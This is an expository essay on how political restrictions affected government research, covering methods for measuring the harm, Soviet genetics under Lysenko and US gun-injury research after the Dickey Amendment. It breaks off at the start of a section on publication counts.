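# How political restrictions on government research affected scientific capacity and knowledge of risk

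## Kinds of restriction and how their effects are measured

Governments pay for much of the research on dangers to the public, such as infectious disease, radiation, firearms and, in the last few years, AI systems. Government agencies do some of this research themselves, and universities do some with government grants. Politicians set the budgets and appoint the people in charge, and they have at times used that power against research whose subject or findings they disliked. A research restriction is a political act that stops or hinders government-run or government-funded research on a subject, whether through laws, funding decisions, orders, dismissals or reorganisation.

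All funders prefer some projects to others, and researchers routinely shape their proposals to suit. Motive distinguishes a restriction from an ordinary refusal to fund a study, but it is often disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, catalogues political interference in federal science. The group assumes in its codebook, *Attacks on Science Tracker* (Barbati-Dajches, Ellickson and colleagues, 2026), that the acts of elected officials and political appointees are politically motivated. This keeps the coding consistent, but it probably includes some ordinary disagreements over policy.

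### Ways of restricting research

Some governments ban research outright, as the Soviet Union did with genetics in 1948 under the influence of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Democratic legislatures more often use the budget. A funding rider is a condition attached to a spending law that can require an agency to spend money in a particular way or deny it money for particular uses, as Stiff explains in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (2020). The Dickey Amendment of 1996, for example, barred the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control. A separate statute, the Antideficiency Act, prohibits spending that breaks such a condition. An official who cannot tell whether a study falls under a rider therefore risks breaking the law by approving it, but risks little by turning it down.

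Governments can also let research continue but control what scientists say about it. Canada's media rules, for instance, required federal scientists to get approval before speaking to journalists. Some governments dismiss scientists, as Nazi Germany did from 1933 when it expelled Jewish and politically suspect scholars from its universities. A dismissed team takes with it tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on by working together and that documents do not capture. Closing an office has the same effect on a whole group at once, and moving one can do nearly as much damage because staff who will not relocate resign. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, moved its economic research service from Washington to Kansas City in 2019.

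These methods leave different kinds of evidence. A ban or a rider has a public text and a date, so researchers can compare the years before and after it. An instruction about press interviews may exist only in internal emails, and its main effect is to prevent interviews from taking place.

### Research capacity and risk knowledge

A restriction can damage research capacity, risk knowledge, or both. Research capacity is the trained people, data, equipment, institutions and steady funding that a field needs to answer new questions. Risk knowledge is what people know about how likely and how severe a harm is, and about what reduces it. An agency that fires its radiation biologists loses capacity at once, but their published work remains available and goes out of date only slowly. Barring the same biologists from sharing their findings publicly leaves the laboratory intact but keeps the public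 from learning what they found.

Most attempts to measure the damage count publications, because databases make that easy. But publication counts lag behind changes in capacity, because papers come from data collected years earlier. A group whose main survey ended this spring can go on publishing from it for a long time. The counts also miss people who are deciding whether to stay. *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, a 2025 survey of early-career researchers with training awards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), covered 1,338 people who had not yet applied for the agency's standard grant for an independent project. Of these, 39% were less likely to apply than a year before, and 8% were more likely. If the 39% do not apply, the loss will not appear in publication counts for years.

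Publication counts measure knowledge of risk even less well. They give twenty commentaries on a hazard more weight than one large study that establishes how many people the hazard kills. They omit unpublished internal reports, even one that leads a regulator to change an exposure limit, and they do not change when officials alter a paper's conclusions before release.

### Counterfactuals and difference-in-differences

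Even a good measure of how a field changed does not by itself show a restriction's effect, since the field might have grown or shrunk anyway. To estimate the effect, researchers also need the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the restriction. They cannot observe this, so they usually estimate it from a similar field that the government did not restrict.

Take an invented example. A restricted field publishes 100 papers in the year before the restriction and 90 in a later year. Over the same period a comparable, unrestricted field goes from 100 papers to 150. The raw fall is 10 papers. Had the restricted field grown as its neighbour did, however, it would have reached 150, so the estimated shortfall is 60. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one change from another:

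(90 − 100) − (150 − 100) = −10 − 50 = −60

The result depends on the assumption, which economists call parallel trends, that without the restriction the restricted field's output would have changed by the same amount as the other field's. The two fields may differ in size, as long as whatever makes them differ does not also make them grow differently. But when they differ in size, the analyst has to choose whether "the same trend" means adding the same number of papers or growing by the same percentage. Suppose the restricted field had been smaller and had gone from 40 papers to 36, while its neighbour added 50 papers, which was growth of 50%. If the restricted field would also have added 50 papers, it would have reached 90, so the shortfall is 54. If it would have grown by 50% instead, it would have reached 60, and the shortfall is only 24.

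Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out two further conditions, both of which political restrictions can easily violate. The first is that the restriction has no effect before it begins. Researchers who see a ban coming may leave early, which lowers the starting figure and hides part of the loss. The second is that the restriction does not affect the comparison group. If 10 of the neighbouring field's 150 papers came from people who had fled the restricted one, the neighbouring field would have grown by only 40 without them, and the true shortfall is 50 rather than 60. If fear makes the neighbouring field cautious too, the estimate will be too small.

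Analysts commonly defend the parallel-trends assumption by showing that the two fields moved together before the restriction. Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence, and similar trends in the past do not guarantee similar trends later. One remedy they review is to assume that, without the restriction, the fields would have diverged no more than they ever had before, and to report a range of estimates. In the invented example, if the yearly changes in the two fields had previously differed by as much as 20 papers, the shortfall would be between 40 and 80. Standard margins of error also require many restricted and many unrestricted groups. Historical cases usually offer one restricted field and a few possible comparisons, so estimates from them are less certain than precise figures make them appear.

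### The chilling effect

A restriction can have a chilling effect, in which researchers or managers avoid work that is still allowed because they fear punishment or losing funding. The best-known study of this effect examines an episode in which the government withdrew no funding.

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected it by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the director of the NIH to justify ten grants, and a committee employee then sent the agency the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had drawn up the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on the list and continued to fund them.

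For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed researchers whose grants had come under attack. She first interviewed 30 of them, for about an hour each, and used their answers to design a questionnaire. In 2006 she sent it to all 162 researchers, and 82 (51%) completed it. About half of the respondents (51%) said that they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 24% reported going beyond rewording: 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing a quarter of respondents as "eliminating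 entire topics". Four people changed careers, one by leaving the country and another by leaving academic research. About a tenth said they were proud to have been targeted, though Kempner found that researchers who saw it as an honour also censored themselves.

The figures rest on what people recalled two or three years after the event. The study had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list, so it cannot show how many would have dropped a study in those years for ordinary reasons. Kempner counted a change as self-censorship only when the researcher blamed the controversy for it, so the count depends on each respondent's judgment of what they would have done otherwise. Kempner therefore wrote that the study could not show cause. Non-response is another weakness. Three people declined to take part because they feared a subpoena, while eight were openly keen to take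 part. The 17% who dropped studies amount to about 14 people. If none of the 80 who did not answer had dropped studies, the share among all 162 would be 9%; if all of them had, it would be 58%. The study is good evidence that public attack can change what some scientists work on even without any loss of money, but it does not reliably show how many scientists change their work.

Later surveys have the same main weakness. Arizona State University's SciOPS panel questioned 280 academic scientists at 131 American universities about their conduct since January 2025, when the second Trump administration took office. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, an article in The Conversation by two of the researchers, reports that over half had reviewed or adjusted key words in proposals and more than a third had abandoned plans on at least one topic. The share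 who abandoned plans is about twice Kempner's 17%, but the question was different, and by then the government was actually cancelling grants.

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) has a comparison group, which the surveys lack. In early 2025 newspapers published a list of words that US agencies were reportedly using to screen grants. The three economists collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 and compared papers from American universities that rely heavily on federal research money with papers from universities that rely on it less. After the list appeared, the share of papers whose abstracts used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.7 percentage points at the dependent universities relative to the others. The result held when they left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, which suggests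 caution more than lost grants as the cause. About half of the fall came from papers whose central question concerned those subjects, so rewording alone may not explain it, although neither half is statistically significant by itself. However, when Rohner and colleagues followed individual authors and classed them by their own university, the estimate shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

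Rewording also makes a loss of research harder to detect. Kempner noted that once researchers had removed the telling words from their abstracts, a keyword search could no longer show whether funding for sexuality research had fallen. The NIH created the same problem in 2025 when it told its staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from awards that did not support such activities. The agency's software assigns projects to spending categories based on their text. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) followed continuing projects in the category for racial and ethnic minority health. Of the projects whose summaries stayed the same, 99.4% kept the category, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, though these projects kept their funding. Reviewers who did not know which projects had lost the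 category examined a random sample of 50 that had, and judged that 42 had met its definition a year earlier. A comparison of yearly totals would therefore have shown minority health research shrinking, when much of the change was in the wording. The edited summaries cannot show whether the research changed as well.

### The selection problem

Historians and journalists write about restrictions that did visible harm, not about a rider that prevented two minor studies, so the well-known cases are a skewed sample. In a hypothetical set of 100 restrictions, 10 prevent 60 papers each and 90 prevent 5 each, for an average loss of 10.5 papers. If scholars document nine of the severe cases and nine of the mild ones, the average loss in the literature is 32.5 papers, about three times the true figure, even though every case history is accurate.

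Catalogues of restrictions cover more cases but have the same problem. Columbia University's Silencing Science Tracker had 96 entries at its launch in 2018, all drawn from media reports, according to Scientific American's *New Climate Censorship Tracker Comes Online*. By January 2026 it had more than 700, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Silencing Science Tracker Revamped* (2026), partly because of a 2019 decision to add state and local government actions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' tracker also draws on news coverage, and it includes restrictions that officials have only threatened. It does not record an action's effects or later reversal, as Barbati-Dajches and colleagues acknowledge. These lists can show which methods governments use and which agencies they target, but not how much harm a restriction typically causes.

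Selection can also lead to undercounting. If a restriction prevents anyone from discovering a hazard, its victims don't know what to blame, so there is no scandal to report. The Columbia tracker's definitions, which The Living Library reprinted, exclude refusals of new grant applications from the budget-cuts category, so that category doesn't count studies that an agency quietly declined to fund.

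## Soviet genetics under Lysenko, and its rebuilding

In August 1948 the Soviet Union banned genetics and replaced it with the doctrines of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Joseph Stalin favoured. Officials dismissed geneticists, closed their laboratories, destroyed their research stocks and withdrew their textbooks. The ban began to weaken in the mid-1950s, but genetics did not fully return to Soviet teaching until after 1964.

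### Soviet genetics in the 1920s

The Soviet government built up the field that it later banned. Its leading figure, the botanist Nikolai Vavilov, thought breeders could end hunger if they had the whole world's crop varieties to work with. He travelled to about 50 countries, built up a unique seed collection, and organised breeding stations and a state system for testing new varieties, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports that his network had 400 research stations and about 20,000 workers when the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, though many of those workers were presumably field staff and not geneticists.

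The field also had close ties abroad. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who discovered that X-rays cause mutations, worked in the Soviet Union for a time, and Soviet geneticists worked in the United States and Germany. In January 1929 more than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad. That year the government made Vavilov president of the new Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which ran farm research across the country.

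In return, the government expected help with the food supply, and soon wanted it faster than breeding could provide. From the late 1920s Stalin forced peasants into collective farms, and agriculture fell into crisis. Geneticists promised new crop varieties within four or five years, while Lysenko promised them within two or three.

### What Lysenko claimed about heredity

Lysenko made his name with vernalization, the practice of moistening and chilling seed before sowing it. Winter wheat, which farmers sow in autumn, needs a spell of cold before it will flower, and vernalization allows them to sow it in spring instead. The effect is real, but scientists in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it before Lysenko and had not found that it raised yields. Lysenko also believed that the chilling changed the plant's heredity, but the offspring of vernalized winter wheat still need cold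 to flower.

Plants and animals inherit genes, which lie on the chromosomes inside their cells. Mutations change genes regardless of what the organism needs, and a plant's growing conditions do not change its genes in ways that adapt its offspring to those conditions. Breeders therefore cross plants and select among the results. Lysenko denied that any special hereditary material existed. In *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), his closing remarks to the session that banned genetics, he said that every particle of a living body possesses heredity, and that changing a body's metabolism changes its heredity. On this view, a breeder could change a crop's heredity by changing its growing conditions. Volotovski notes in *On One Unsightly Page in Soviet Science History* (2018) that experiments published in 1944 had already pointed to DNA as the carrier of heredity.

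Lysenko's main evidence was a grafting experiment. He grafted a tomato variety with yellowish fruit and the usual deeply cut leaves onto one with red fruit and leaves like a potato's. He then sowed seed from the fruit of the lower plant, the rootstock. Most of the seedlings resembled the rootstock, but six had cut leaves, and several of these bore yellow fruit. Lysenko concluded that sap from the graft had carried hereditary traits into the rootstock.

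The botanist Petr Zhukovsky suspected accidental cross-pollination. Lysenko answered that such a cross gives red fruit in the first generation, which is correct, because the gene version for red masks the one for yellow. But he did not rule out a simpler error, that stray seeds of the grafted variety had been sown, which would have grown into the plants he displayed, with cut leaves and yellow fruit. Lysenko gave no total number of seedlings and mentioned no ungrafted plants grown for comparison, so his audience could not judge how often such plants appeared without grafting.

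Lysenko also objected that genetics rested on chance and reduced biology to "bare statistics". But geneticists use chance to make predictions. If both parent tomatoes carry one gene version for red fruit and one for yellow, each seed has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the yellow version from both, so about 25 of every 100 plants will bear yellow fruit. By rejecting statistics, Lysenko also rejected the means of testing whether his own farming methods worked.

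### Debates and arrests, 1929–1941

In November 1929 four specialists wrote in a farming newspaper that vernalization was promising but needed thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. In 1931 the government ordered its immediate use. By 1935 Lysenko reported that 40,000 farms were vernalizing cereals on 2.1 million hectares, but by then it was clear that the method took too much labour and could reduce germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, and in a speech to a congress of collective farmers in February 1935 he presented the dispute over vernalization as part of the class struggle. Stalin showed his approval.

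Geneticists debated Lysenko's supporters at a large meeting in December 1936, when the Great Purge had already begun. In April 1937 Lysenko complained at a meeting of the agricultural academy that its leaders gave him too little support. The authorities shot the academy's president, Aleksandr Muralov, and two deputies soon afterwards. In all they shot 12 of its 52 full members between 1936 and 1938, and Lysenko became its president in 1938. In June 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent, a Marxist theorist of biology, complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943.

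Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. A former student of Vavilov's took over the plant institute Vavilov had led and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers there. At the plant institute alone, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs, according to an incomplete list that Borinskaya and colleagues cite. The purge affected every profession, so not all of these losses can be attributed to views on heredity, and no exact count exists of the geneticists who died. The survivors continued to teach genetics, do research and criticise Lysenko until 1948.

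### The August 1948 session

After the war the geneticists seemed to be gaining influence. Anton Zhebrak, a plant geneticist, asked the Party leadership to restore genetics at the agricultural academy and change the management of Lysenko's institute, and in September 1945 the Party gave him a post in its central office. In April 1947 the Party's secretaries received a report that the academy had confined itself to Lysenko's narrow interests and that most of its members had in effect stopped working there. Volotovski concludes that Lysenko's political position was weaker at the end of 1947 than before the war.

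Lysenko wrote to Stalin on 27 October 1947 to ask for official action against genetics, which he said Western countries developed for eugenics and racism, not for farming. He also reported on the branching wheat he was growing from 200 grams of seed that Stalin had given him. He had promised that it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. Stalin replied four days later, promising the Party's support. He wrote that the only scientific ideas in biology were those of Ivan Michurin, a dead fruit breeder whose name Lysenko had attached to his own doctrine.

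Even senior officials did not know that Stalin had decided to back Lysenko. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the Party's science section, criticised Lysenko before a gathering of Party officials. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign, but Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance, as Siegelbaum recounts in *Lysenkoism in Biology*. Stalin personally reviewed the draft of Lysenko's report on biology. He received Lysenko in the Kremlin on 27 July to approve it, according to Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*.

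The agricultural academy's session opened four days later, with about 700 people present. Of the 56 speakers, eight defended genetics. One of them, Iosif Rapoport, who studied chemicals that cause mutations, said that biologists were close to understanding the nature of genes. At the end Lysenko announced that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it". From then on, disagreeing with him meant defying the Party. Three of the eight recanted at once and four did so later. Rapoport refused, and the Party expelled him. He could not return to science for about ten years.

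### Closed laboratories and changed textbooks

On 23 August 1948 the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss staff who had opposed Lysenko's followers and failed to teach their doctrine. Three days later the governing board of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main research body, issued the decree published as *Michurinist Biology* (1948). The decree removed the head of the biology division and closed three laboratories, including the one in which Nikolai Dubinin studied chromosomes. It also ordered changes to research plans, journal boards, book publishing and graduate training. In an accompanying resolution, *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), the board confessed that its direction of biology had been "unsatisfactory".

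Moscow University lost the entire staff of its departments of genetics and Darwinism. At least three Soviet biologists killed themselves. Officials withdrew and destroyed several biology textbooks. They also destroyed mutant strains, the living stocks that geneticists breed over many generations to trace particular genes. A lost strain can be replaced only if another laboratory has kept it.

The Academy of Sciences lost fewer people in the purge than the universities did. Its president was the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother. He wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful", but in public he accepted Lysenko's doctrine and promised to eliminate its opponents' work. In return, the Party let him carry out the purge internally.

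In Lithuania, scientists' memoirs describe a mild campaign in which academy leaders criticised colleagues as a formality and some researchers slightly changed their topics. *Lysenkizmas ir Lietuva* (Blazyte-Bauziene, 2010) questions that account, suggesting that such changes may have seemed minor to people living through the arrests, mass deportations and forced collectivisation of 1948–49.

In 1950 officials extended the campaign to physiology, cell biology and microbiology, holding sessions to impose approved doctrines on these fields. As a result, biologists outside genetics also lost work.

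### The figure of 3,000 biologists

Many accounts say that more than 3,000 biologists were dismissed or imprisoned, often citing Vadim Birstein's history *The Perversion of Knowledge*. The nearest thing to an official estimate comes from Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed the Academy of Sciences' commission on the history of Soviet genetics. In a passage that Borinskaya and colleagues quote, he counted 127 teachers dismissed in autumn 1948 alone, including 66 professors. He put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership posts after the session at "several thousands of people".

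A figure of 3,000 is consistent with that estimate but no more certain. The quoted passage gives no list or method for the larger number. It counts demotions as well as dismissals, does not say that everyone was a biologist, and does not mention prison. Most of the arrests and executions that Borinskaya and colleagues describe took place between 1936 and 1941, so "dismissed or imprisoned" combines two waves of repression. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate of how many people lost jobs or rank after August 1948.

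Job losses can be a misleading measure of the purge of geneticists. Beresten and Sukhomlyn (2026) studied how the campaign against genetics unfolded in the region around Dnipropetrovsk, Ukraine. In the archive of an agricultural institute there, they found that most of the staff dismissed in 1948 had lived under German occupation or been deported to Germany, which made them politically suspect. Among them were a chemistry assistant and a laboratory assistant from the military department. Counting everyone who lost a job at such an institute would therefore overstate the purge of geneticists. But a count limited to formal dismissals would miss those who resigned rather than give up genetics, such as the population geneticist Sergei Chetverikov, and those who kept their posts by changing subject.

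### Where genetics survived

Some plant breeders kept their methods and changed what they called them. Pavel Lukyanenko had used genetics to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the 1948 session that he had followed Michurin. Applicants for American grants used the same tactic half a century later when they reworded their applications, though Soviet breeders faced far worse penalties.

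Physicists had more room to resist because the state needed them for nuclear weapons. Officials dropped a planned session to condemn quantum physics and relativity for the same reason. Repression and censorship eased after Stalin died in March 1953. In 1955 three biologists, Vladimir Aleksandrov, Daniil Lebedev and Yuri Olenov, wrote a letter to the Party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. More than 300 people signed the letter, including the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes such as Yuli Khariton and Mstislav Keldysh. Lysenko then lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, though he remained adviser on farming to the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and briefly regained the presidency in 1961.

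The physicists also offered geneticists places to work. In 1956 and 1957 the Academy of Sciences set up genetics laboratories inside its physics institutes, where Lysenko's allies had little say over appointments. In 1958 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, opened a radiobiology department in his Institute of Atomic Energy. Radiation damages genes, so the institute had a practical reason to employ geneticists, who went on to study the genes of microbes there. The department became a separate institute of molecular genetics in 1978. The chemist Nikolai Semenov also helped by taking Rapoport into his Institute of Chemical Physics in 1957.

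Distance from Moscow also gave some protection. In 1957 Khrushchev approved a new science city near Novosibirsk in Siberia, about 1,500 miles east of the capital. According to The New York Review of Books, its founders hoped to escape political and administrative interference. The city became home to a new Institute of Cytology and Genetics, so Siegelbaum's statement that all genetic research stopped until the mid-1960s is too strong.

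These refuges were insecure while Khrushchev backed Lysenko. The Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and Soviet newspapers began to print attacks on Lysenko. Early in 1965 the Academy of Sciences dismissed him as director of its Institute of Genetics, as Time reported in *Genetics* (1965). Keldysh, who had signed the 1955 letter and was now the Academy's president, said that Lysenko's theories must face "free discussion and normal verification".

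### How long recovery took

When Soviet genetics recovered depends on what is counted as recovery. The dates in this table come from Borinskaya and colleagues. Each marks when something that the 1948 session had ended first resumed, even if it had not regained its earlier scale.

| What returned | First return | Years after 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics lectures at Leningrad University | 1955 | 7 |
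| Genetics laboratories in the Academy of Sciences | 1956–57 | 8–9 |
| A genetics textbook | 1963 | 15 |
| Genetics in teaching programmes generally | After October 1964 | 16 or more |

Recovery time, strictly defined, starts when a restriction is lifted, but this restriction has no single end date. It could have ended with the concessions that followed the 1955 letter, about eight years before the first textbook appeared, or with Khrushchev's fall, a year after the textbook.

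Genetics teaching took longest to rebuild. A student who entered university in the autumn of 1948 could graduate, complete a doctorate and start teaching by the late 1950s without ever taking a genetics course. Informal retraining made up for some of this. Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky, a geneticist who had spent two decades in Germany and then been a prisoner, taught at summer seminars in the Urals from the mid-1950s. But after Lysenko's fall, his followers kept their posts in many agricultural colleges and went on training students. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 until 1978.

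Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that the ban held Russian biology back just as molecular biology was emerging abroad, and that the consequences persist today. Volotovski, who runs a molecular biology laboratory in Minsk, believes that Soviet science overcame the damage, though with some losses. Neither article measures the lag, for example by comparing publications or citations. Nor does either include a comparison like the economist Fabian Waldinger's, which contrasted German university departments that lost scientists under the Nazis with those that did not.

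The evidence establishes that the ban on genetics did serious and lasting harm to Soviet biology, but not how far it set molecular biology back. That setback would be difficult to measure. Soviet physics is a poor comparison because the state favoured it, and so are other branches of Soviet biology, because officials attacked several of them in 1950. A comparison with genetics in the West would mix the effects of the ban with those of the war and of Soviet isolation. A comparison that starts in 1948 would also begin after the purges had killed or imprisoned many of the field's leaders.

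### Harm to farming

Time's 1965 claim that the lack of free research had contributed heavily to the poor performance of Soviet agriculture is plausible, but this harm is much harder to isolate than the harm to science. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33, when mass vernalization had barely begun. Collectivisation and the state's seizure of grain had already damaged farming, and droughts made matters worse. About two million died in the famine after the war, which Beresten and Sukhomlyn attribute to drought and to grain quotas that farms could not meet.

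Both famines came before the ban on genetics, so the ban cannot have caused either. But they helped Lysenko, because Soviet leaders wanted a quick remedy and someone to blame.

Lysenko's method of vernalization also took labour and spoiled some seed on farms that were short of both. No one knows how much grain was lost as a result, because the authorities ignored the specialists who had asked for proper trials in 1929. Comparing treated and untreated fields on the same farms would have separated the effect of the method from those of weather and collectivisation.

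The ban may have done more harm over the long run, by preventing new crops and techniques from being developed. Some breeding continued, as Lukyanenko's career shows, and at the 1948 session the physiologist Boris Zavadovsky pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with geneticists' wheat and rye. Other ideas were not pursued, including the geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky's proposal to control insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, so that many of their offspring with wild insects would die. No one can say how much food this method would have saved. *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* describes how the proposal was disregarded in the Soviet Union during the turmoil of the 1930s, decades before genetic pest control became established elsewhere.

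### Why the state banned genetics

Historians disagree about the cause. Valery Soyfer, a molecular biologist who emigrated from the Soviet Union, emphasises dictatorship and ideology. Stalin believed that organisms inherit characteristics acquired during life, and Lysenko's promise to remake nature fitted the state's plans to transform society. Stalin's letter of October 1947 supports this view, because in it he took a side on the scientific question itself.

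The historian Nikolai Krementsov gives more weight to international politics and to rivalry among scientists. In his account, the Party leadership had no particular bias against genetics, and rival groups of scientists used whatever openings its policies gave them. The wartime alliance with Britain and the United States helped the geneticists, who could point to their standing abroad. When the Cold War reached a crisis in the summer of 1948, their foreign ties made them suspect. Glazko and Cheshko also stress competition between scientific schools in *August–48* (2013). They argue that Stalin's motives were mainly practical, since he thought Lysenko could solve the food problem. They add that Khrushchev gave Lysenko just as much support.

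Borinskaya and colleagues argue that Lysenko's victory was certain, rejecting the idea that the geneticists nearly won. The dates partly support this. Stalin promised Lysenko his support in October 1947, months before the crisis of summer 1948 and while Party officials were still criticising Lysenko. But the promise stayed private, and the ban on genetics came only after relations with the West had collapsed. Stalin's beliefs and his hopes for the harvest best explain why he sided with Lysenko, and the Cold War helps explain the timing of the ban.

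Ideology alone also does not explain why communist governments treated genetics differently. East Germany hardly adopted Lysenko's doctrine. Hungarian scientists were criticising it by 1953, and Polish newspapers stopped promoting it after 1956. In Romania, the doctrine lasted until the mid-1960s.

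## Gun-injury research in the United States since 1996

In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, from spending its injury-prevention money on promoting gun control. Although the United States never outlawed gun-injury research itself, as the Soviet Union outlawed genetics, the CDC funded very little of it for the next two decades. Congress began funding it again in 2020, but in 2025 the Trump administration laid off most of the CDC's violence-prevention staff.

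### The 1993 study of guns in the home

The CDC opened its National Center for Injury Prevention and Control in 1992. The centre studied injuries the way epidemiologists study disease, by looking for risk factors that people could change. The CDC funded researchers including Arthur Kellermann, an emergency physician who wanted to know whether a gun in the home protects or endangers the household.

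Kellermann and colleagues published their best-known study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. They used a case-control design, which compares people who have suffered a harm with similar people who have not. The researchers identified 444 homicides in victims' own homes in three urban counties. They looked for a neighbour of the same sex, race and age range for each victim, and asked about guns, drink, drugs and violence in both households. This produced 388 matched pairs.

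About 45% of the victims' households had kept a gun, compared with about 36% of their neighbours' households. The odds of having a gun were 45 to 55 among victims and 36 to 64 among neighbours, a ratio of about 1.5. More of the victims' households also rented, had only one member, used illegal drugs or had a history of fights. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers put the ratio at 2.7, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 4.4. Because homicide is rare, this means that households with a gun had roughly 2.7 times the homicide risk of those without one.

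John Lott, an economist who argues that gun ownership deters crime, presented a House committee with the main objections. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, Lott (2019) pointed out that people in danger are more likely to arm themselves. He said the same method could show that hospitals kill people, since those who die are more likely than their neighbours to have been in hospital recently. He also objected that a study of deaths leaves out the attacks that a gun prevented, and said that the gun kept in the home was the murder weapon in only eight of the 444 cases, though his testimony cites no source for that number.

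The point about danger is the most serious, because statistical adjustment can account only for the dangers that interviewers recorded. Kellermann's team acknowledged that some victims might have bought a gun because of a threat. The study showed that guns in the home are associated with homicide there, but not how much of the extra risk the guns caused.

### The campaign against the injury centre

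Gun owners' organisations regarded gun-injury research as advocacy at public expense. In 1994 Mark Rosenberg, who led the CDC's injury centre, told a reporter that he wanted to change how Americans saw guns, as had happened with cigarettes, which had become "dirty, deadly—and banned". The remark gave opponents reason to doubt that the centre would choose its projects impartially, though it does not show that any study was wrong.

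The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun owners' lobby, campaigned to have the centre abolished. The campaign failed, but in 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, led an effort in the House to cut $2.6 million from the centre's budget, the amount it had spent on gun research the year before. Negotiators from the House and Senate later restored the centre's full budget but reserved the $2.6 million for research on traumatic brain injury.

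The spending law of September 1996 also contained the rider now known as the Dickey Amendment. Under it, none of the CDC's injury-prevention money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control".

### From a ban on advocacy to a near ban on research

The rider did not define advocacy. A study finding that a gun law saved lives would help people who wanted such a law, and officials could not be sure that Congress would distinguish reporting the finding from promoting the law. The transfer of the $2.6 million suggested that it would not. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that the rider left CDC officials and researchers uncertain about what they could study and led to large declines in funding. The uncertainty discouraged research, as did the cuts, which Rosenberg later said had "terrorized people".

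Fifteen years later, Congress used similar wording in its spending law for 2012 to extend the restriction to the whole Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, the main American funder of medical research. In 2009, NIH-funded researchers had reported that people in Philadelphia who were carrying a gun were more likely to be shot in an assault than people who were not.

The CDC and the NIH then responded differently to almost identically worded restrictions. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and a month later President Barack Obama directed the CDC to resume research on gun violence. Congress did not provide the $10 million he requested for this work, and the CDC did little. The NIH went ahead with money it already had. In 2013 it used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement for the first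 time, according to Wiebe's *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* (2024). Lott found that federal funding for firearms research averaged $10.8 million a year from 2015 to 2018, and that 89% of it came from the NIH.

The wording alone therefore did not make research impossible. The NIH had a large general budget, and Congress had never cut it by the amount the agency spent on gun research, so its managers had less to fear. Even so, the extension may have discouraged them at first. Based on Lott's figures, federal funding averaged about $4.4 million a year in 2008–2010 and $1.9 million in 2011–2014, though a few large grants could account for much of that difference.

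The rider never applied to the Justice Department, which continued to fund gun research on a small scale. Sceptics cite this spending as evidence that the government went on supporting such research. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, searched for papers that acknowledged federal money. They found 20 from 1997 to 2013, or about one a year, that credited the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency. The institute also funded work on different subjects from the health agencies. Suicide accounts for more than half of American gun deaths. Only 4 of the institute's 60 papers from 1985 to 2022 dealt with it, compared with 57% of papers funded by health agencies.

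The same search found 145 papers from 1997 to 2013 that acknowledged funding from a health agency, compared with 38 from 1985 to 1996. Older papers acknowledged funders less reliably, so these counts probably exaggerate the rise. But the later total shows that the term "near ban" fits the CDC but not the federal government as a whole.

### Did publications fall?

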